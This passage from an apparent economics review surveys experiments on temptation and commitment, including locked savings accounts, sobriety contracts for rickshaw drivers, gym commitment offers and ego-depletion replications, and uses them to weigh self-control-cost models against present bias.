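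Thirty-one subjects never surfed and never committed. If self-control is costly, this is puzzling wherever commitment was free, because someone who was going to refuse every offer could have committed and avoided the effort of resisting. Subjects who passed up free commitment and still never surfed either found the offers fairly easy to refuse or liked having the option to surf.

### Gratitude for a restricted lunch

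In *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, Krawczyk and Woźny asked how people feel when someone else restricts what they can eat right now, whereas commitment usually means restricting a future choice. At lunch, a person whose present bias makes them want a brownie should resent anyone who takes it away, but someone trying to resist it should be grateful.

The experiment offered 199 people in Warsaw a free lunch of either a burger or turkey with vegetables. In an earlier survey of 135 other people, about half preferred the burger for eating now, but most preferred turkey as part of their diet for the coming year. Each participant decided whether a stranger's menu would be burger only, turkey only or a free choice between the two. They also decided how much of 5 zloty, a little over a euro, to give to whoever was choosing for them, depending on which menu that person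 picked. The experimenters tripled the gift.

On average, participants rewarded a free choice most generously, but a minority preferred restrictions. Sixty-five participants restricted the stranger's lunch, 40 to turkey and 25 to the burger. These 65 gave about 1 zloty less for a free choice than for the restricted menu they rewarded most, while the other 134 gave about half a zloty more. For a future lunch, 20.6 percent of all participants committed to a dish in advance, and they also tended to restrict others and reward restrictions. Krawczyk and Woźny conclude that self-control costs explain this combination of attitudes better than present bias does.

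The detailed rewards make that conclusion doubtful. Only 14 people, or 7 percent, gave the largest reward to someone who made them eat the turkey, less for a free choice and the least for the burger, as a resister should. Twice as many, 29 people, did the reverse. A few of them may have found the turkey more tempting, as a small number did in the survey. A simpler explanation is that people are pleased when a stranger correctly guesses what they want, which would account for the rewards for turkey just as well without temptation.

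Some participants may also approve of restrictions regardless of what is on the menu. Krawczyk and Woźny consider this possibility but think such people are very rare. Yet they found that voters for the conservative Law and Justice party were more likely both to commit themselves and to restrict others, which suggests that political outlook has some influence. The method also assumes that people give more for menus they like, an assumption the experiment did not test separately.

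### Workers who preferred flexibility

In some settings hardly anyone wants a smaller menu. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Dean and McNeill, 2014) hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to add three-digit numbers. A low contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums, a high contract paid 40 cents for 50 sums, and a flexible contract let the worker aim for either. After trying all three, workers chose between pairs of contracts, with small side payments to measure the strength of their preferences.

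Dean and McNeill excluded 48 percent of the 239 workers for careless answers, such as turning down a bonus worth more than either contract. Of the remaining 124, 43 (35 percent) would pay for the flexible contract over both of the others. Only seven (6 percent) showed demand for commitment by being willing to pay for a smaller menu. Random answers would have produced a share of at least 16 percent by either benchmark Dean and McNeill calculated.

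Workers who paid for flexibility also tended to use it. Those who paid to add the low target were more likely to stop at 20 sums, and those who paid to add the high target were more likely to reach 50. In another treatment, Dean and McNeill randomly set the number of sums needed for the high target only after workers had chosen a contract, and demand for flexibility rose. Both results suggest that workers wanted a larger menu because they didn't know how hard they would feel like working. Huynh (2020), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Dean, also found that a preference for flexibility was more common than one for commitment, and too common for random noise to explain.

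These results show that people don't automatically rank a combined menu below its better half, which makes it less likely that the resisters' ranking in the New York experiment was just a habitual answer. They also show that the demand for commitment depends heavily on the situation. Toussaert chose a story that would arouse curiosity and made reading it an obvious mistake for anyone who wanted the money, whereas stopping after 20 sums is reasonable on a tiring day.

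The contracts also offered little protection to a worker who felt tempted to slack. The high contract removed the reward for stopping at 20 sums, but every contract allowed people to do nothing and earn nothing. A worker who feared giving up early could have found the high contract riskier than the flexible one, because stopping at 49 sums would earn them nothing. Dean and McNeill suggest that this kind of uncertainty may be one reason why people with self-control problems so rarely ask for commitment.

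## Laboratory measurements of the effort of resisting

In Toussaert's experiment, people who could have read the story did somewhat worse at their task, although most of them never read it. Their worse performance may be a sign of the effort of resisting, and this evidence doesn't depend on how anyone ranks menus. Other researchers have looked for that effort with brain scanners, grip sensors and tests of fatigue.

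### Waiting with the temptation in reach

Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, compared resisting a temptation with removing it. They tested 58 heterosexual men in Cambridge and scanned another 20 in Amsterdam, using pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear as rewards. Each man first rated 400 pictures. Those he liked most became his large rewards, and those he liked only mildly became his small ones. He could see a small reward at once or wait about 4, 7 or 10 seconds for a large one. Every trial lasted 19 seconds, so choosing the small reward never shortened the session.

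The men faced this decision in four versions:

| Task | Decision at the start | Small picture available during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Willpower | None | Yes |
| Choice | Small picture now, or a binding decision to wait | No |
| Precommitment | Whether to remove the small picture | Only for those who kept it |
| Opt-Out | Small picture now, or a non-binding decision to wait | Yes |

Both groups got the large picture more often in the Precommitment task than in the Willpower or Opt-Out tasks. The Cambridge men also got it more often than in the Choice task, even though a decision to wait was binding there too. In the Choice task the small picture was available immediately, while in the Precommitment task participants decided a few seconds before it became available. In Amsterdam, the difference between these two tasks was not statistically significant.

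The men who gave in most often in the Willpower task gained most from commitment, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. Part of this correlation arises because Crockett and colleagues measured the gain by comparing the Precommitment task with the average of the other three tasks, which included the Willpower task. Counting large pictures also misses the benefit to a man who waited every time but hated it, because his count would not improve.

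The brain scans are more direct evidence of whether resisting takes effort. Crockett and colleagues compared brain activity during the wait in the Willpower task with activity during the wait in the Choice task, using only trials in which the man ended up with the large picture. Several regions that earlier studies had linked to holding back impulses, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were more active when the man could still take the small picture. So an option he didn't take changed his brain activity, as we would expect if resisting takes work. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has no term for that work. But men in the Choice task had decided before the wait began and men in the Willpower task had not, so some of the extra activity may have come from still deciding.

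A different region, at the very front of the brain, was more active when men made a binding decision to wait than when they made a non-binding one. Its activity also became more closely linked to that of the regions involved in resisting, especially in the men who gave in most. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people use this region to judge when commitment is worthwhile. With 20 men, the correlations are imprecise. The result also fits both families of models, because in both, people must anticipate a problem before they commit.

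### Committing without expecting to give in

Crockett and colleagues assumed that people commit because they expect their willpower to fail. Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, tested that assumption with 59 men aged 18 to 77 and the same kind of pictures. In an effort task, the large picture required two, four or six squeezes of a handgrip, each with at least half the man's maximum strength, while the small picture required no effort. In a delay task, the large picture required a wait of 4, 7 or 10 seconds. On half the trials, the men could first remove the small picture without penalty. On the other half, they could switch to it at any time.

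The men committed on about half the trials that allowed it. Offering commitment raised their chance of getting the large picture from 79 to 83 percent in the effort task and from 71 to 77 percent in the delay task. Yet even when they couldn't commit, they rarely abandoned a large picture after choosing it, doing so on 0.5 percent of trials in the effort task and 1.7 percent in the delay task.

Studer and colleagues fitted two models to these decisions. In the willpower model, a man tries to suppress the appeal of the small picture, and commits when he expects to fail. In the motivation model, the value of the small picture is an opportunity cost that reduces his net motivation to work for the large one. If we use the long-run totals from the lunch example as values, the motivation to choose the apple is 10 − 4 = 6 when the brownie is available and 10 when it isn't.

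The willpower model predicts that men will be keenest to commit when the large picture is barely worth the effort, whereas the motivation model predicts that they will be keenest when they clearly prefer the large picture. The men's decisions followed the second pattern in both tasks, but the motivation model fit only modestly better. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance, it scored 0.64 in the effort task and 0.61 in the delay task, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 for the willpower model.

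This result is weaker evidence against present bias than it looks, because the willpower model is not quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A sophisticated person with present bias commits only to things they prefer in advance. If six squeezes seem too many even in advance, they have no reason to commit, whereas the willpower model predicts that they will be most eager to commit in that case. It is harder to explain with present bias why the men so rarely gave up midway. They might still have feared choosing the small picture at the start. Without commitment, they missed the large picture on about a fifth of effort trials, and very few of those misses came from changing their minds midway.

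The comparison also didn't test self-control costs, because suppression in the willpower model can fail but carries no such cost when it succeeds. Someone who has to resist temptation would commit only when they preferred the large picture, because someone who is going to take the small one has nothing to resist. The men behaved this way, but so would someone who felt no temptation and pressed the commitment button just to indicate which picture they wanted. A small charge for committing would have helped to separate the two explanations.

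The motivation account lies between the two families of models. As with self-control costs, an option can matter even when nobody takes it. But in the equations of Studer and colleagues, choices are partly random, and removing the small picture helps by ruling out the chance of picking it, which is close to the logic of random lapses. If a person would have eaten the apple anyway, weaker motivation need not have made their lunch any worse. A value learner that adopted this account would count a better diet as the benefit of removing the brownie. If it assumed temptation preferences instead, it would also count the person's relief at not having to resist.

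### Resisting and other mental effort

If resisting is a kind of mental effort, people who dislike mental effort should be worse at it. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013), in *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, tested this with 50 Princeton students. On each trial, students picked one of two patterns on a screen to reveal a coloured number. The colour determined whether they had to judge the number as odd or even, or as above or below five. One pattern changed the colour 90 percent of the time, so students often had to switch rules, and the other changed it 10 percent of the time. Nobody told them about the difference, but on average they came to favour the easier pattern.

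Kool and colleagues then compared each student's preference for the easy pattern with two measures of self-control: a 36-item questionnaire about everyday habits, and 100 choices between a gift card that day and a larger one two to ten weeks later. The more a student avoided mental effort, the less self-control they reported (a correlation of −0.38) and the less often they chose the later card (−0.49). Present bias does not obviously explain this link, because neither pattern had any later payoff.

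The researchers also reanalyzed brain scans from two of their earlier studies of mental effort, focusing on the parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that other teams had linked to dieting and to waiting for money. Activity there during a demanding task predicted how much people later avoided the task and how weakly their brains responded to the payment for it.

In some models, the cost of self-control comes from exerting control, and in others it is the pleasure that the short-run self gives up. Kool and colleagues think these results favour the first kind. Only the first kind explains why people who dislike a dull number task should also have poor self-control. That fits poorly with the account of Studer and colleagues, in which the cost comes from the forgone reward. Both accounts could be partly right, since resisting a stronger temptation usually means giving up more pleasure and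 exerting more control.

The evidence is correlational, though, and a third trait such as carelessness might lower both scores. Both measures of self-control recorded how often people managed to resist temptation, or said they did, not how hard it was.

### Mental load and fatigue

People choose cake more often while memorising a longer number. Memorising and self-control may share a limited capacity, or the load may only raise the cost of each unit of restraint. To illustrate the first explanation, suppose that resisting *z* units of temptation costs *z*²/3. Refusing the brownie, with a *z* of 3, then costs 3, as before. If memorising the number takes as much capacity as resisting 3 units, doing both costs 6²/3 = 12. The number alone accounts for 3 of that, so refusing the brownie adds 9. This is more than the 6 units the apple is worth over the brownie, so the person chooses the brownie.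 The second explanation predicts the same choice if the load triples a constant cost per unit, which also raises the cost of refusing from 3 to 9.

The two readings give different predictions for weak temptations. Refusing a plain biscuit with a *z* of 1 normally takes a third of a unit of effort. The load raises this to 2⅓ units under the shared-capacity reading, seven times as much, but only triples it under the other. An experiment to distinguish them would therefore need several desserts, some more tempting than others. It would also have to account for the simpler possibility that people holding a number in their heads don't stop to think about their diet.

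A larger body of research has looked at restraint over time. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier survey of published studies found that depleted people did worse than rested ones by an average of 0.62 standard deviations (*d* = 0.62). With an effect that size, a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 67 percent of the time. They also cite a later analysis that corrected for bias in small studies and found an effect close to zero.

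The first large replication, with more than 2,100 participants, failed to reproduce the depletion effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*. The magazine *Discover* reported an effect size of 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero, and noted that only one of the 23 laboratories had predicted a null result. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) found no depletion in another multi-laboratory project. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) found a small effect of 0.10 across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people. Excluding participants who might have been answering at random raised it to 0.16.

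The most thorough test of short tasks, supported by several believers in the theory, was *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The team asked experts to nominate typical procedures, then ran two of them in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. Some participants crossed out letters under varying instructions and then tried unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then answered questions that needed careful estimation. The planned analysis, which excluded 30 percent of participants, found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.3, the team's chosen alternative. Including everyone gave a significant effect of 0.08. With either estimate, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than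 a randomly chosen rested one only about 52 percent of the time.

In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues suspected that the earlier tasks were too easy. Their 2,078 participants, in 14 samples around the world, spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding test of attention. They then had to respond to some signals and hold back on others in a second task. This time the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it barely varied between samples.

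Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, considers ego depletion established and blames earlier failures to find it on procedures that did not tire people enough. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, replies that long effort produces ordinary fatigue, which nobody doubted, while brief tasks never gave consistent results. They disagree more about the name than the facts, since Baumeister also calls depletion a kind of fatigue. Half an hour or more of hard mental work makes people measurably worse at controlling their responses afterwards, but a few minutes has little or no effect.

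The short tasks are the closer comparison for convex costs, because refusing a brownie takes seconds. Their results give little reason to think that refusing one dessert makes the next much harder to refuse. A long afternoon of difficult work might make dessert harder to refuse, although participants in these large studies crossed out letters and watched for signals, with nothing tempting in front of them.

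Fatigue also seems to make effort less attractive rather than impossible. Baumeister reports that depleted people can still perform well for a good enough incentive, though they are more tired afterwards. That fits a rising self-control cost better than the fixed limit on willpower in Masatlioglu and colleagues' model. Exertion may also change the temptation itself. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) examines the idea that self-control makes the brain's reward system more responsive. If so, the brownie's *v* in the lunch example would rise after a hard morning, while the cost of resisting each unit of *v* stayed the same.

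### Temptation when the reward is uncertain

If self-control costs are convex, temptation is also easier to resist when the choice might not count, such as when a cook serves the chosen item only half the time. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts no change, because halving the chance of getting each option halves both values and leaves their order the same.

Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation: Immediacy and certainty*, reviews a 1995 experiment in which Keren and Roelofsma asked people to choose between receiving $50 and receiving $55 four weeks later. The table shows how many preferred the $50.

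| | $50 now or $55 in 4 weeks | $50 in 26 weeks or $55 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment certain | 82% | 37% |
| Payment has a 50% chance | 39% | 33% |

Uncertainty made people almost as patient as a six-month delay did. However, the money was hypothetical, and temptation isn't needed to explain the result. People often give extra weight to a sure thing, as in the Allais paradox. Only an immediate payment is certain, because something can always go wrong with a later one, so a preference for certainty can look like present bias.

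Reddinger ran a version with real work. Online workers had to count the zeros in rows of digits, and divided about 360 rows between one Wednesday and the next. They chose a split on the Monday before and chose again on the first Wednesday, with the work about to start. Present bias would show up as a wish on Wednesday to do less that day than they had planned. The workers also faced different odds that their Wednesday choice would be the one that counted. Among the 180 who finished, the estimates of β were:

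| Chance that Wednesday's choice counts | Estimated β | β under a quadratic self-control cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.58 (starting point) |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Present bias was strong when the choice was certain to count and absent when it had a 10 percent chance of counting. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the self-control cost rises with the square of the temptation. The extra weight on the present should then shrink roughly in proportion to the chance that the choice counts. When the choice is certain to count, β is 0.58, so the present gets 1.72 times the weight of the future, an extra weight of 0.72. Halving the extra weight gives a β of 1/1.36, or about 0.73. All three predictions are within one and a half standard errors of Reddinger's estimates.

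A liking for certainty would instead predict a sharp change as soon as there was any doubt. The difference between 100 and 50 percent was small and not significant, which slightly favours the convex cost, although the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a jump. The groups also differed in something other than their odds, because only workers in the top two rows of the table knew in advance the rate at which they could trade rows of work between the two weeks. Knowing the rate may have made the work feel more real, or people may have thought less carefully about choices that probably wouldn't be carried out.

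Economists often ask participants to make many choices and then carry out one at random. If Reddinger's result holds more widely, this practice weakens the temptation they are trying to measure.

### What brain data can settle

A brain measurement might distinguish someone who resists temptation from someone who has random lapses, even if both rank every menu the same way. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, shows that two models that fit the same choices can be separated if they predict different brain signals for those choices. Suppose both people eat the apple today, but the resister had to hold back while the other happened not to be tempted enough to give in. A reliable measure of effort would differ between them, and Crockett and colleagues' comparison of successful waits is a step towards such a measure.

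Zhu allows this conclusion only if the signal tracks the same quantity across many tasks and rival models do not explain it equally well. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex does not meet the second condition, because Kool and colleagues linked it to demanding tasks that contain no temptation.

Even a good measure of effort might only rank self-control costs. If all we know is that more effort produces more brain activity, a scan could show that a brownie is harder to resist than a biscuit, but not that resisting it has a self-control cost of 3 units. Measuring the cost in units would require brain activity to rise linearly with the cost, and a way to convert one into the other.

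Zhu's main example is smoking. Teenagers who rationally accept the risk of addiction and teenagers who smoke in response to cues could take up smoking at the same rate and respond identically to an expected price rise. The two accounts imply different learning signals in the brain, so scans could in principle tell them apart. Existing scans can't, because they mostly record people looking at pictures of cigarettes rather than deciding whether to buy them.

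Measurement cannot settle which standard of welfare to use. Suppose a scan recovered every number in the present-bias version of the lunch example, where β is 0.4. It would confirm that removing the brownie helps by the morning self's standard and hurts by the lunchtime self's, but it would not show which standard should count, or whether the effort of resisting is itself a loss. Zhu extends the argument to AI systems trained on human ratings. Their internal reward signal is also just a quantity in a model, and a designer who treats it as the user's welfare has to defend that choice separately.

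## Demand for commitment and household spending

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually look for self-control problems by offering people a commitment and counting how many accept. That count alone can't distinguish between the models, so it helps to know what the same people do without the commitment and how much they will give up to get it.

### Small stakes and small prices

*Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment* (Casari, 2009) examines whether people reverse their choices because their preferences change or because the future is uncertain. Uncertainty alone gives people no reason to close off options, so Casari takes widespread demand for commitment as evidence of changing preferences.

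Most of the subjects who reversed their choices accepted commitment when it was free, but fewer than one in five would pay $2 for it. They were choosing between $100 early and $110 late, so commitment was worth at most $10 to anyone who would rather have money sooner, and most of these subjects valued it at less than $2.

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) observed people without a commitment before offering them one. Students at Berkeley earned $100 for seven weeks of dull tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters. In week 1, they used sliders to divide tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, with the work about to start, they divided the same tasks again, and the 80 students in the main sample assigned about 9 percent fewer tasks to that day than they had planned. The estimated β was 0.89 for work. For choices between dated payments, it was 0.97 to 0.99,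 which is close to no present bias.

Before a second round, the students could choose whether their early plan or their later one would have a 90 percent chance of counting. When the choice was free, 59 percent favoured the early plan. When 25 cents was at stake, most students chose whichever plan left them with more money. 91 percent favoured the later plan when favouring the early one meant forgoing 25 cents, and 90 percent favoured the early plan when it earned them 25 cents.

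Such low prices may be reasonable. Students who committed had earlier put off 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. A task took about 50 seconds, so the students who committed had postponed an average of about three minutes of work by a week, and preventing that might well be worth less than 25 cents. Augenblick and colleagues are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the response to price.

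Sophisticated present bias predicts the link between postponing work and wanting commitment. Temptation preferences can also explain it, because a slider lets people give in to temptation partway. A student might put off four tasks and resist putting off ten more with some effort, but the data record only the four postponed tasks and not the effort.

### Locked savings and payments for sobriety

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients a locked savings account. Clients chose a date or a target balance and couldn't withdraw money before reaching it, except in an emergency. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, but 202 clients (28.4 percent) still opened one. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports take-up of 42 percent for another Philippine account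 that restricted withdrawals, and 27 percent for one with regular instalments.

After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in the control group. That average includes people who declined the account, and it equals 81 percent of what clients had saved before. Some clients must therefore have saved money that they would otherwise have spent or kept elsewhere. But a resister who opened the account to avoid the strain of leaving savings alone would have saved the same amount without it. We can't tell from the average how many such clients there were, and Ashraf and colleagues conclude only that take-up supports "both (or either)" the temptation model and hyperbolic discounting. The bank also encouraged clients to name a savings goal, which may itself have increased savings.

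Save More Tomorrow, an American programme, had much higher take-up. Employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Lipman and Pesendorfer report that 78 percent of those offered the programme joined, and that 80 percent of these stayed in through at least four rises. But the agreement wasn't binding, so the programme's success may owe as much to inertia as to a wish for commitment.

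People paid far more for commitment in Schilbach's (2019) *Alcohol and Self-Control*, an experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai. The drivers visited a study office every day for three weeks and took a breathalyser test. A sobriety contract paid 120 rupees on days they arrived sober and 60 on other days. Some drivers could choose each week between this contract and a flat payment. About half preferred the contract to a flat 120 rupees, which would have paid at least as much every day. About a third preferred it to a flat 150, giving up 30 rupees on each sober day and 90 on each other day, or 10 to 30 percent of a day's earnings.

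Drivers who received the sobriety contract were 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober. They drank about as much overall, because they mostly moved their drinking to later in the day.

The drivers who wanted the contract seem mainly to have wanted to change their behavior, although a driver who would have arrived sober anyway might also accept a loss to make staying sober easier. Drivers whose sobriety had improved during the study were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the contract over a flat 150 rupees. That difference is borderline significant, and it fits present bias or random lapses better than a wish only to make staying sober easier.

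Schilbach suggests several reasons why these men paid for commitment when others don't. On average, they had been drinking for more than a decade. They spent a large part of their income on alcohol and had already tried the payments before choosing. They may also have found it easier to forgo a study payment than to hand over money they had earned.

### Groceries and lunches

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, tempted people and then offered to remove the temptation. They ran a free grocery delivery service for 389 customers in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Customers chose a basket from 20 foods a week in advance. At the door, the delivery person surprised them with more of the same foods and let them make up to four exchanges. Forty-six percent exchanged something, and their final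 baskets had less fruit and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat.

Before later deliveries, customers could commit to keeping their order, and 53 percent did. Those who had kept their first order were more likely to commit (60 percent) than those who had changed it (44 percent). By these figures, about six in ten of those who committed had turned down every exchange the first time.

Sadoff and colleagues infer that the people with the biggest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Temptation preferences suggest instead that some customers may have found it unpleasant to refuse the extra food and wanted to avoid doing so again. A third possibility is that they had never wanted to exchange anything, and chose commitment because it was free and spared them a conversation on the doorstep. A small fee for commitment would have helped to show which customers felt tempted.

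Offering commitment made no detectable difference to the food people received. We would expect this if most of those who committed were going to keep their order anyway. Any relief at not having to refuse food would not show up in the baskets.

In Toussaert's weight-loss study, staff at New York University ranked lunch reimbursement plans that covered different foods. Schilbach's survey of the literature lists the demand for commitment in that study as 48 to 65 percent. Wanting a plan that excludes unhealthy food is like asking the cook to remove the brownie. But Toussaert didn't observe what the participants ate, so some may have expected to give in and others to resist.

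### Why so few people pay

In the lunch example, where the apple is worth only 10 units, a sophisticated person with a β of 0.4 would give up as much as 6 to have the brownie removed, and a resister as much as 3. If everyday temptations did this much harm, people should be willing to pay a lot for commitment, but apart from the rickshaw drivers, few groups are. Schilbach cites one other exception, a study by Casaburi and Macchiavello in which 86 percent of Kenyan dairy farmers accepted a price 15 percent lower in exchange for less frequent payments.

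One reply is that people are naive, but this defends present bias better than self-control costs. People who underestimate their self-control costs should still pay something for commitment. Resisters also feel the strain every time they resist, so they have many chances to learn how unpleasant it is. If they pay only a few cents, the simplest explanation is that resisting bothers them very little.

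*When Commitment Fails* shows in theory that offering commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problem but can harm those who only partly understand it, because they may choose a penalty too weak to change their behaviour and then have to pay it.

Another reply is that people value flexibility. *Commitment Vs. Flexibility* models savers who expect both to be tempted and to learn something useful about their own needs, so every restriction limits their ability to act on what they learn. Suppose the apple is always worth 10, while the brownie is worth 13 on 40 percent of days and its usual 4 on the rest. A person who eats the brownie every day values the full menu at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 13 = 7.6, so they would give up as much as 2.4 units to have only the apple available. A resister, who values the full menu at 7 on ordinary days, values it at 9.4 overall and would give up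 only 0.6. If the brownie is the better lunch on 50 percent of days, as in the case described earlier, the resister would give up nothing and the other person would give up 1.5.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, find that uncertainty also weakens the demand for commitment to exercise. In one of their examples, going to the gym is a bad idea at least one day in five, perhaps because the person is ill or busy. In that case, nobody who believes their β is 0.8 or higher wants any commitment to go.

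The kind of commitment matters too. Many of these offers leave the tempting option available and attach a penalty to it. Suppose the person at lunch must pay a fine later if they eat the brownie. With a β of 0.4, the brownie is worth 6.4 at lunch minus 0.4 times the fine, so any fine above 3 units makes them choose the apple. They never pay the fine, and the menu's value rises from 4 to 10.

The same fine does not help a resister whose short-run self ignores the future. The brownie is just as tempting at lunch, resisting it still has a self-control cost of 3, and the menu is still worth 7. This person would pay to have the brownie removed from the menu but not to have a fine attached to it. If the temptation is itself forward-looking, as in the model of Krusell and colleagues, a future fine does make the brownie less tempting. Still, low demand for penalties is weak evidence against self-control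 costs, and offering the same people both a penalty and a removal would be a better test than offering either alone.

### Accepting opposite commitments

People may also accept a commitment for reasons unrelated to temptation. Carrera and colleagues tested for this by offering 1,248 members of an American gym commitments to go more often and commitments to go less often. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. They also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went fewer times than that.

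| Threshold | Accepted the contract to go at least this often |
|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% |
| 12 visits | 49% |
| 16 visits | 32% |

Between 27 and 34 percent of members accepted contracts to go to the gym less often. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the opposite contract at the same threshold. No model of temptation in this report explains why someone would accept both, because a person who fears skipping the gym gains nothing from a penalty for going.

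Carrera and colleagues suggest that some members misjudged what the contracts were worth, and that others felt some pressure to say yes. Random mistakes in a yes-or-no choice don't cancel out. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 percent will accept it. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since only 3.5 percent of members failed an attention check. Members also didn't confuse the two contracts, since those who expected to go often were more likely to accept a contract to go more and less likely to accept one to go less.

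Take-up also fell when members learned more about themselves. Carrera and colleagues showed some of them their past attendance and told them that members of this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made their forecasts more realistic and reduced take-up of the contracts to visit more often by 8 percentage points. If accepting a contract were a sign of self-knowledge, take-up should have risen. A better explanation is that members now saw a greater risk of missing the target and losing the $80. Among those who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35 percent missed the target.

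As an alternative measure, Carrera and colleagues asked members how much they would pay for a small bonus on each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. Someone who would pay more presumably wants the bonus to change their behaviour. On average, members would pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit the bonus would produce. This amount rose when members received the information about overestimating, as a measure of self-knowledge should. It was almost unrelated to whether they accepted a commitment contract.

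Setting aside the first dollar, which attracted some interest for its own sake, Carrera and colleagues found that members who expected a bonus to make no difference to their attendance would pay almost nothing beyond what they expected to earn from it. This counts slightly against self-control costs, because a member who always goes but struggles against the temptation to stay at home might have paid something to make going easier. As with the fine at lunch, though, money that arrives later may not make staying at home any less tempting.

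Carrera and colleagues use the forecasts, payments and attendance to estimate that members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84. Without any bonus, members forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. The researchers assume quasi-hyperbolic discounting rather than test it against a rival model, so their estimates can't show whether members found it a strain to make themselves go.

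The opposite contracts weaken the evidence from many of the earlier results, especially where commitment was free and people accepted it only once. Toussaert's weight-loss study was also noisy. According to Carrera and colleagues, only a third of its participants gave rankings that fully fit any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control. Demand for commitment is better evidence when people accept a certain loss to get it, or when they choose it repeatedly. Schilbach's drivers chose three times over two weeks, and their demand, if anything, rose slightly. Social pressure could still have influenced them, since the surveyors who took their answers were visibly interested in sobriety.

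Noise explains only part of the take-up at the gym. Just over half of the members who accepted a contract to go more turned down a contract to go less, and some of them may have wanted what they chose. But even in that group, acceptance was not associated with a greater willingness to pay for a change in behaviour. A value learner that saw one of these members sign up would have learned little about whether that member wanted help getting to the gym.

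### Looking for temptation in household accounts

Spending records avoid some of these problems because households don't have to understand an unfamiliar contract. If readily available money tempts households, their liquid wealth should affect how their spending changes over time, even after accounting for interest rates and patience.

To see why, take the saver in the nightclub model who has no bank, so that all liquid wealth *w* is within reach. The self-control cost of spending only *c* is γ[u(w) − u(c)]. Saving a dollar now gives the household an extra dollar to spend next year, but also an extra dollar to resist spending. With logarithmic utility and no uncertainty, the best plan satisfies

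c_{t+1}/c_t = δ(1 + r) × [1 − (γ/(1 + γ)) × c_{t+1}/w_{t+1}]

where *r* is the interest rate. If γ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and wealth drops out. If γ is positive, spending grows more slowly in households that spend a large share of what is within reach. A researcher with data on spending and liquid wealth can estimate γ from the strength of that relationship.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and δ(1 + r) is 1, so that a household free of temptation would keep its spending constant. Two households will each spend $40,000 next year. One will have $50,000 within reach, including that year's income, and the other will have $400,000. The equation implies that spending falls by 16 percent between this year and next in the first household and by 2 percent in the second. An extra dollar adds more to temptation when a household has little money, so the first household has less reason to save.

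Other things can affect the same relationship. Impatient households run down their wealth and their spending falls over time, which looks like temptation. Households that can't borrow, or that save in case of a bad year, tend to increase their spending over time when their wealth is low, which can hide the effect of temptation. The reliability of an estimate of γ therefore depends on how well it accounts for patience, borrowing limits and risk.

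Present bias is harder to rule out. A present-biased saver knows that their future self will spend part of any dollar they save sooner than they would now like. They also have less reason to save when the next self will spend a large share of an extra dollar, which is typical of households with little liquid wealth. In the simplest case, where all wealth is liquid and there is no further income, the two models predict exactly the same spending when β and γ are matched as in the lunch example, so spending data from this case cannot distinguish them. A γ of 0.25 corresponds to a β of 0.8, and if δ is 0.9, both savers spend about 12.2 percent of their wealth each period, compared with 10 percent for someone free of temptation.

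The two models predict different demand for locked savings. Suppose a household has $50,000 available and will spend $40,000 this year. A bank offers to lock up the other $10,000 until next year. A sophisticated present-biased household gains nothing, because it will spend $40,000 either way. A household with self-control costs benefits because it no longer has to resist spending the $10,000. With a γ of 0.25, that relief is worth as much as a 5.7 percent increase in this year's spending, or about $2,300.

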